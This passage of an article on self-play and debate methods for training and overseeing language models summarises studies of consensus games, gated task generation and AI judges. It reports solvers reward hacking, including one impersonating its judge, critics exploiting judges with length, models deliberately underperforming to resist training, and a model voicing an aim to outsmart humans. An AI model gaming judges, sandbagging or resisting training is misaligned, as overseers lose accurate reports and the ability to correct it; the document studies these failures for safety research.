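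The solver's reward does not reveal this problem. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), a model's reward for agreeing with itself jumped at about the time its accuracy on new questions collapsed. *From the Inside Out* (2026) found that a model's agreement with itself rose much faster when it trained on its own votes than when it trained on correct answers, with no matching gain in accuracy.

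### Checking tasks outside the model

An external check can reject a bad task before the solver trains on it. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) tested how much such a check matters, using a 4-billion-parameter model that wrote Python programs and predicted their output. The check admitted a program only if it ran successfully and gave the same output twice. They rewarded the solver either for predicting the true output or for agreeing with its own other answers. They repeated the experiment in a small artificial language where every valid program has exactly one output, a whole number.

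| Solver's reward | Python, gate | Python, no gate | Artificial language, gate | Artificial language, no gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True output | 0.71 | 0.002–0.006 | 0.61 | 0.50–0.58 |
| Agreement with itself | 0.67 | 0.002–0.007 | 0.60–0.63 | 0.18–0.38 |

The figures are accuracies, and the model started at about 0.14 in Python and 0.53 in the artificial language. The ranges cover two ways of measuring task difficulty when computing the proposer's reward. Without the gate, the Python training set filled with programs whose output could vary from run to run, and even a solver rewarded for predicting the true output collapsed. That solver held steady in the artificial language, where such programs are impossible. The solver rewarded for agreement collapsed in both languages without the gate and improved in both with it.

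Pu and colleagues conclude that filtering tasks matters more than choosing the right reward. But in the formula they give, the proposer earns 1 − *s* even when *s* is 0, so it earns most for tasks the solver never solves. Their experiment therefore doesn't show whether a reward that is zero both when *s* is 0 and when *s* is 1 would also prevent the collapse.

They also found that, without a gate, measuring difficulty against the true output made the agreement-rewarded solver collapse faster. They think this is because the proposer then wrote cleaner tasks, on which the solver could more easily settle on a single answer. That can't be the whole explanation, because the gate also admits only clean tasks, and the solver didn't collapse when the gate was used.

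The gate can leak a little without obvious harm. Pu and colleagues tested this with the solver rewarded for agreement:

| Share of failing programs admitted | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.674 |
| 5% | 0.668 |
| 20% | 0.651 |
| 40% | 0.004 |

At 5 per cent, the gap between the solver's agreement with itself and its true accuracy on the training tasks had already grown from 0.16 to 0.44. A developer who tracked only test accuracy would have missed this early warning.

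A strict gate doesn't ensure a supply of useful tasks. Late in training, fewer than 1 per cent of the proposer's tasks entered the training set, and the solver stopped improving. Pu and colleagues suggest adding outside tasks occasionally.

Documents can provide an external check on subjects where code can't. *SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) gives the proposer a passage from a collection of 20,000 documents. The proposer writes a question and takes the answer from the passage, and the solver has to answer without seeing the passage. This training raised a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's average score on maths and general reasoning tests from 35.8 to 44.9, and the gain was smaller when the proposer had no documents.

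Taking answers from documents makes them more likely to be correct, but the solver may still lack the information it needs. For example, the proposer might ask what year the passage's author moved house and offer four choices. A solver that guesses is right a quarter of the time. SPICE's proposer earns exp(−(*v* − 0.25)²/0.02), where *v* is *s*(1 − *s*) and *s* is the solver's success rate, so this question earns 0.82 out of a possible 1. The proposer's instructions ask for questions that the solver can answer without the passage, but the reward doesn't enforce this.

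*Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026) has the proposer describe an optimisation problem in words and write code that solves it. The solver sees only the description. Running the code confirms that it produces an answer, but not that the description matches the problem the code solves.

### Instructions with no single right answer

External checks are hardest to find for the tasks closest to alignment, such as following a user's instructions helpfully. *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (Kuba, Gu and colleagues, 2025) has one model write instructions as the proposer and respond to them as the solver. A reward model trained on preferences scores the responses. In the zero-sum version, the proposer earns the negative of the solver's average score, so it is rewarded for writing instructions that the solver can't follow well.

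Examples from training show how the proposer's instructions can change. After 500 rounds, the proposer generated a question about how Montessori classrooms differ from traditional ones. After 1,000, it generated a request for a submarine that could dive to 100 metres using only a 12-litre scuba tank, and after 1,500, a request for a new programming language in under 1,000 characters.

Anchoring keeps the proposer from writing meaningless text, but some runs still degenerated into what Kuba and colleagues call "adversarial nonsense". With one reward model, the solver learned to answer most instructions in Python, even when that was plainly unhelpful. This is reward hacking, and changing the proposer's reward would not fix it.

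They therefore added a quality score from 0 to 7, which the original model assigns. Two points depend on whether the instruction is clear and the other five on the response. Both players receive this score on top of their other rewards, so the game is no longer zero-sum. A higher score from the reward model lowers the proposer's reward, while a higher quality score raises it. If the two scores rose and fell together by the same amount, the proposer would have no reason to make its instructions harder.

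Kuba and colleagues used GPT-4o as a judge to measure how often each trained model's responses beat those of the original 3-billion-parameter Llama model. The original would win about a third of the time against itself because the comparison allows ties.

| Training | Starting from the original model | Starting from the model trained on existing instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Existing instructions | 40.9% | – |
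| Self-play without the quality score | 40.1% | 40.0% |
| Self-play with the quality score | 40.6% | 43.1% |

The quality score made little difference when training started from the original model. It helped more in the second stage, where self-play without it slightly lowered the win rate. Even with the score, performance fell on a set of ordinary chatbot requests, perhaps because the proposer tended to produce neat, structured instructions.

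Capability games also need separate safety checks, because verifying that answers are correct does not test a model's aims. The reasoning of a Llama model trained with Absolute Zero included a stated aim to outsmart "intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues call this an "uh-oh moment" and say that such training still needs oversight.

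## Getting training to reach the informative equilibrium, and checking that it did

Some bad equilibria remain even when the payoffs are right. Babbling, for example, can be an equilibrium even when both players would get higher payoffs by communicating. In such games, the equilibrium that training reaches depends on the players' initial strategies and how those strategies change during training. The designer can influence both, but still has to test the trained players, because a training run that has converged can look much the same whichever equilibrium it has reached.

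### Anchoring in the consensus game

A language model can answer a question directly or judge whether a suggested answer is correct, and the two methods often disagree. *The Consensus Game* (Jacob, Shen and colleagues, 2023) turns these methods into two players, a generator and a discriminator. A coin toss decides whether the generator must give a correct or an incorrect answer, which it picks from a short list. The discriminator sees only the answer and guesses which instruction the generator received. Both players get 1 if the guess is right and 0 if it is wrong.

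Suppose the question is where Barack Obama was born, and the list contains Honolulu and Nairobi. The players score perfectly if the generator outputs Honolulu when given "correct" and Nairobi when given "incorrect", and the discriminator labels Honolulu correct and Nairobi incorrect. They score just as well if both players swap the two cities. Both strategy pairs are equilibria, because the payoffs reward agreement whether or not it matches the truth.

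Jacob and colleagues therefore penalise each player for moving away from its initial strategy, which comes from the pretrained model. The penalty is λ times the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities has moved from another. After *t* rounds, the generator gives each answer a probability proportional to:

- exp[(*Q* + λ log *g*) / (1/(η*t*) + λ)]

Here *g* is the answer's initial probability and η is a learning rate. *Q* is the probability that the discriminator would guess the instruction correctly from that answer, averaged over all the rounds so far and halved because each instruction comes up half the time. The discriminator follows the same rule with the roles reversed. After many rounds, 1/(η*t*) approaches zero and the expression approaches *g* × exp(*Q*/λ).

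For example, suppose the generator, given the input "correct", initially outputs Honolulu 40 per cent of the time and Nairobi 60 per cent. The discriminator labels Honolulu correct 90 per cent of the time and Nairobi correct 10 per cent of the time, so *Q* is 0.45 for Honolulu and 0.05 for Nairobi. If the discriminator didn't change and λ were 0.1, the two weights would be 0.4 × e^4.5 ≈ 36 and 0.6 × e^0.5 ≈ 1, and the generator would output Honolulu 97 per cent of the time. If λ were 1, the weights would be almost equal, and it would output Honolulu about half the time.

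In the full game the discriminator adapts too. If the generator's initial behaviour when told "incorrect" is the mirror image of its behaviour when told "correct", the equilibria are:

| λ | Generator says Honolulu when told "correct" | Discriminator calls Honolulu correct |
|---|---|---|
| Initial strategies | 40% | 90% |
| 1 | 50% | 90% |
| 0.3 | 75% | 95% |
| 0.1 | 99% | 99.9% |
| 0.1, other stable equilibrium | 1% | 6% |

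This two-answer game has only one equilibrium when λ is above 0.25. With a weaker penalty, the Nairobi code can remain an equilibrium, as the last row shows. Jacob and colleagues set λ to 0.1 in their main experiments. At that strength the penalty doesn't rule out the wrong code here, but the update rule still reaches the right one because it starts from the two initial strategies.

However, an anchored player inherits the reference model's mistakes. If both players had initially favoured Nairobi 60 per cent of the time, the game with λ at 0.1 would have raised that to 99.5 per cent, and they would have agreed almost perfectly on the wrong answer. A stronger anchor would limit that exaggeration, but it would also keep a mistaken generator from learning much from a better discriminator.

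Jacob and colleagues tested the method on LLaMA models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, without changing the models' weights. The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly. The "rescaled generator", which is the generator's starting point in the game, gives less weight to answers that the model would also produce when prompted for an incorrect one.

| Test and model | Generator | Rescaled generator | Discriminator | Generator at equilibrium |
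|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult school science, 7B | 47.3 | 56.5 | 42.7 | 58.7 |
| High-school reading, 13B | 47.9 | 58.9 | 55.1 | 62.1 |
| General knowledge, 7B | 30.4 | 30.5 | 40.4 | 39.4 |
| Helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, 13B | 60.2 | 57.9 | 69.2 | 61.1 |

On the first two tests, most of the improvement came from rescaling, and the game added two or three points. On the last test, the discriminator alone scored higher than the players did together. Anchoring the discriminator firmly (λ = 1) and the generator loosely (λ = 0.01) raised the equilibrium discriminator's score to 70.6, but a designer would have to know in advance which player to trust.

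### Past opponents and forced moves

In the consensus game, each player responds to the average of the other's past strategies instead of the latest one. Averaging matters most when the players' interests conflict. In the coin game described at the beginning, suppose both players show heads and each responds only to the other's latest move. The one who wants the coins to differ switches to tails, the other follows, the first switches back to heads, and the cycle repeats forever. If each responds to the other's whole history instead, the proportion of heads that each has shown approaches one half, which is the equilibrium.

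Only the average of a player's past choices converges, and its latest choice can still be predictable. A designer who trains a defender this way may therefore need to keep several past versions and choose among them at random. Training against past opponents also keeps a player from forgetting how to handle attacks that current opponents no longer use. But it doesn't help players escape from babbling, because if a partner has always babbled, the average of its past versions babbles too.

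Forcing occasional random moves can help training reach the informative equilibrium. In one bad equilibrium of the erasure channel, the prover always sends a blank and the verifier always answers 0.5. Suppose the designer makes the prover choose at random among its permitted messages on 10 per cent of questions. On yes questions it can send either a proof or a blank, so 5 per cent of those questions come with a proof. The verifier learns to trust proofs, and the prover then earns more by sending them. Economists use the same idea in trembling-hand perfection, a refinement that keeps only equilibria that withstand small mistakes.

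Random moves work here because the prover can send a proof only when the answer is yes. In cheap talk, a random message is unrelated to the truth, so the receiver has no reason to act on it. The designer would have to force honest messages instead. If a sender who always says "high" has to be honest 5 per cent of the time, the receiver hears "low" only when the state is low, so it learns to act on that message. The sender can then raise both players' payoffs by being honest the rest of the time. Forcing honesty requires the designer to know the truth in the forced cases, and it fails if the sender prefers the receiver to be misinformed.

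Forced moves also don't stop a prover that commits first from concealing the answer whenever it has a choice. For language models, a random move can't just be random words. The harmless seeds in Self-RedTeam serve a similar purpose by giving the defender requests that a winning attacker would stop sending. The rarer such moves are, the less they affect the average reward, and the more training the players need to learn from them.

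### Testing the trained players

No single test detects every failure. The table shows which of three problems each test can reveal.

| Test | Players ignore each other | Players share a private code | One player has an exploitable weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace a player with a null strategy | Yes | No | No |
| Freeze one side and train the other | No | Only if the new training rewards deception | Yes, if the training is strong enough |
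| Match players from separate training runs | No | Yes, unless the runs developed the same code | Sometimes |
| Compare the judge's accuracy with and without the transcript | Yes | No | No |

To run the null-strategy test, a designer might replace the prover with one that always sends a blank message, or the critic in a debate with one that always raises the same objection. If nothing else changes, the original player contributed nothing. A large change shows that the other players respond to it, but they may be responding to a tell. The change can also have an uninteresting cause, such as the judge having less to read. Arcadia Alignment controlled for length by giving its proposer extra room to think, equal to the longest critique and rebuttal. Debate still produced more accurate answers on programming problems and visual puzzles, but the extra thinking helped more on Lean proofs.

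Freezing one player and training the other measures how much the second player could gain by changing strategy. This test exposed the verifiers that had relied on how a cooperative prover usually behaved, because the new prover was rewarded for fooling them. But a babbling equilibrium also passes the test, since neither player can gain by changing strategy alone.

Pairing players from separate training runs reveals arbitrary conventions. If one run of the consensus game learned that Honolulu means "correct" and another learned that Nairobi does, each player would earn 1 with its own partner and 0 with the partner from the other run. Babbling players would earn 0.5 with any partner. Runs that start from the same pretrained model may develop the same arbitrary code, so it is better to include a partner from a different model family.

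A designer can also match players from different stages of one run. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) does this because a steady win rate can mean either that both players have stopped improving or that they are improving at the same speed. The paper trains one model both to solve maths problems and to criticise the solutions, then matches each role against opponents from slightly earlier and later in training. The solver improved until about 40 per cent of the way through training and the critic until about 25 per cent, with no clear sign of cycling. This is evidence that both had stopped improving, but a player can stop improving without having found its best response.

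### Whether a debate helps the judge

The most direct test of a debate is whether the judge gets more answers right after reading it. Early experiments with language models often used reading-comprehension questions where the debaters could see the passage and the judge could not. Khan and colleagues reported in 2024 that debate helped in this setting. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison to nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and questions about images. When the passage was hidden, judges did better with a debate than without one, though not as well as when they read the passage themselves. On the other tasks, debate gave a small advantage or none.

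Debaters can help the judge simply by quoting the hidden passage, so these gains don't show that debate exposes false arguments. The same experiments offer better evidence of that. When a single model chose an answer and argued for it, the judge was as likely to accept a wrong answer as a right one. When an opponent could reply, the judge rejected wrong answers much more often and right answers slightly more often.

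Arnesen, Rein and Michael went on to train the debaters, again with a passage hidden from the judge, in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024). They first trained a better-calibrated judge because, according to the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, the AI judge in earlier work had believed a lone advocate about 90 per cent of the time. The judge's accuracy rose as the debaters got better at winning, but it did not rise significantly when a single model argued unopposed.

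Newer experiments let the judge see everything the debaters see. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a strong model proposes a solution and a critic says whether it agrees. The table shows how much the critic improved a weaker judge's verdicts, compared with letting the proposer defend its solution alone. The score, macro-F1, gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions. The last column shows how often the judge did its own checking when its verdict was correct.

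| Debater and judge | Task | Change in score (points) | Judge's own checking, without and with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Visual puzzles | +15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Visual puzzles | +14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Qwen3.5 122B, Qwen3.5 35B | Programming | +14.0 | 99% → 98% |
| gpt-oss 120B, gpt-oss 20B | Programming | +1.4 | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5 35B, Qwen3 4B | Programming | −0.2 | 67% → 53% |

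With a simpler prompt, the gain for the larger Qwen pair fell to 7.3 points. The last two changes are small enough to be due to chance. In those pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's opinion instead of checking it. Since both problems occurred together, five pairs aren't enough to tell which one mattered. Where debate did help, almost all the benefit came from the first critique. Adding rebuttals left 94 to 99 per cent of verdicts unchanged.

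Debate may help human judges where it doesn't help AI judges. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people to choose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar technology, before and after reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent after the debate, but fell slightly, from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent, when only one model argued.

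The 16-point gain in human accuracy is less impressive than it looks. The participants started below chance, partly because the researchers had recruited about half of them for holding a mistaken belief about the technology. If the debate had only confused everyone into guessing, accuracy would still have risen to 50 per cent. The percentages imply 92 participants, too few to show that the final accuracy of 57.6 per cent is better than guessing. Combining several people's votes, weighted by confidence, raised the final accuracy to 65.3 per cent.

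The same debates had mixed effects on the accuracy of AI judges without an implanted belief. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, while the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3 to 47.5. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9, though that drop could be due to chance. A designer who replaces human judges with a cheaper model therefore has to repeat the accuracy test for that model.

Average accuracy can also fail to show that a judge is exploitable. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people read debates about detective stories and name the culprit. In most of the debates, the researchers rewrote one side's arguments to use jargon, logical fallacies, extra length or an early framing of the case. This moved verdicts towards the rewritten side by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether that side was right or wrong.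 The researchers kept only rewrites that swayed at least one of six AI judges, so ordinary debates probably contain weaker manipulation. Training could produce stronger manipulation, although the effects might partly cancel out if both debaters used the same tricks.

A cooperative exchange can be easier to judge than an adversarial one. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) has two models work through their differences together. For one pair of models, this raised accuracy over debate by 6.3 per cent for the weakest judges but lowered it by about 3 to 4 per cent for stronger ones. But training that rewarded the models for reaching agreement would give them no incentive to expose an error they shared.

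### What changes once the debaters train

All but one of these experiments used debaters that were not learning from the judge's verdicts. Training on those verdicts gives debaters time to find the judge's weaknesses. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) describes a model that was trained on its own judgements of grade-school maths answers, with no answer key. The share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72 to 94 per cent, while true accuracy stayed at 20 per cent. Zhou detected the discrepancy by comparing some answers with a key that the judge never saw.

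Training experiments by Kenton and colleagues show that a critic can slow this process. Their judge was a frozen, weaker Gemini model that voted eight times on each solution. The solver's reward was the share of votes for its solution, and the critic's was the share against it. Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. The solver learned to insert text that impersonated the judge, and was doing so in about 90 per cent of its solutions by 30 per cent of the way through training. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed about as closely related to the truth as at the start.

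Peak accuracy was 74.7 per cent with a critic and 72.6 without, compared with 77.3 for a model trained on the correct answers. Accuracy also stayed near its peak with the critic, which was the larger practical benefit. A developer without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop training, so a method whose accuracy falls after its peak is risky to use.

The critic moved towards a null strategy. Early in training it often admitted that a solution was correct, but later it rarely did, even when its instructions told it to. Under these payoffs, the critic earns nothing by persuading the judge that a correct solution is correct. The judge therefore learns almost nothing from the fact that the critic objects, and has to assess the content of the objection. Some objections pointed to real gaps in the reasoning, and others were quibbles about the wording of the problem.

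In early runs, the critic won almost every debate by writing at length, which the judge mistook for quality. Limiting critiques to between 50 and 150 words prevented this, but left less room to explain a subtle mistake. Kenton and colleagues think critics will exploit the judge by default unless the designer restricts them. Preliminary runs with a frozen critic did no better than runs without one, which suggests the critic has to keep learning. Optimising the critic made little difference in Arcadia Alignment's simulation, but the solver there wasn't trained and so had less opportunity to learn a fixed critic's weaknesses.

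### Players that do not try to win

Every argument about equilibrium relies on players finding and adopting better strategies, but reinforcement learning can reward only what a model actually does. If a model solves a task in one attempt out of ten, a batch of 64 attempts will almost certainly include a success to reinforce, but the chance falls to about 0.6 per cent if the model deliberately limits itself to one success in 10,000.

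In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) study models that change what they try during training to influence its result. They fine-tuned language models to underperform in particular ways, then used reinforcement learning to try to bring out the hidden ability. The models resisted this training on biosecurity and AI research tasks while still performing well on related tasks. Current frontier models, without this fine-tuning, sometimes reasoned explicitly about suppressing their exploration when they had enough information about their training. They did so more often when they picked up the information from their environment than when they were told directly.

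This shows that models can resist training, but it doesn't show that any has done so in an alignment game. Reluctance can also be easy to train away. When Kenton and colleagues instructed their solver to give wrong answers, training overrode the instruction and accuracy recovered to about its usual peak. The solver probably still gave enough correct answers for training to reinforce. A model that consistently avoided correct answers would be harder to retrain.

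Holding back undermines the tests for equilibrium as well as the training. If a debater never tries the argument that would expose its opponent, further training against a frozen opponent brings no gain, and the pair appears to be in equilibrium. Copies of the same model may all avoid the same argument, so matching separate runs wouldn't reveal the problem either. The debate safety-case sketch does not adequately address this possibility.

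A designer could use a different model as the challenger, preferably one with a separate training history, or show the suspected player a few examples of strong play and then resume training. If the player quickly starts to win, it had not been playing its best response. But the examples might have taught it something new, so the designer should also check whether it had already shown the same skill on related tasks. Both methods require a person or another model that can identify stronger play.
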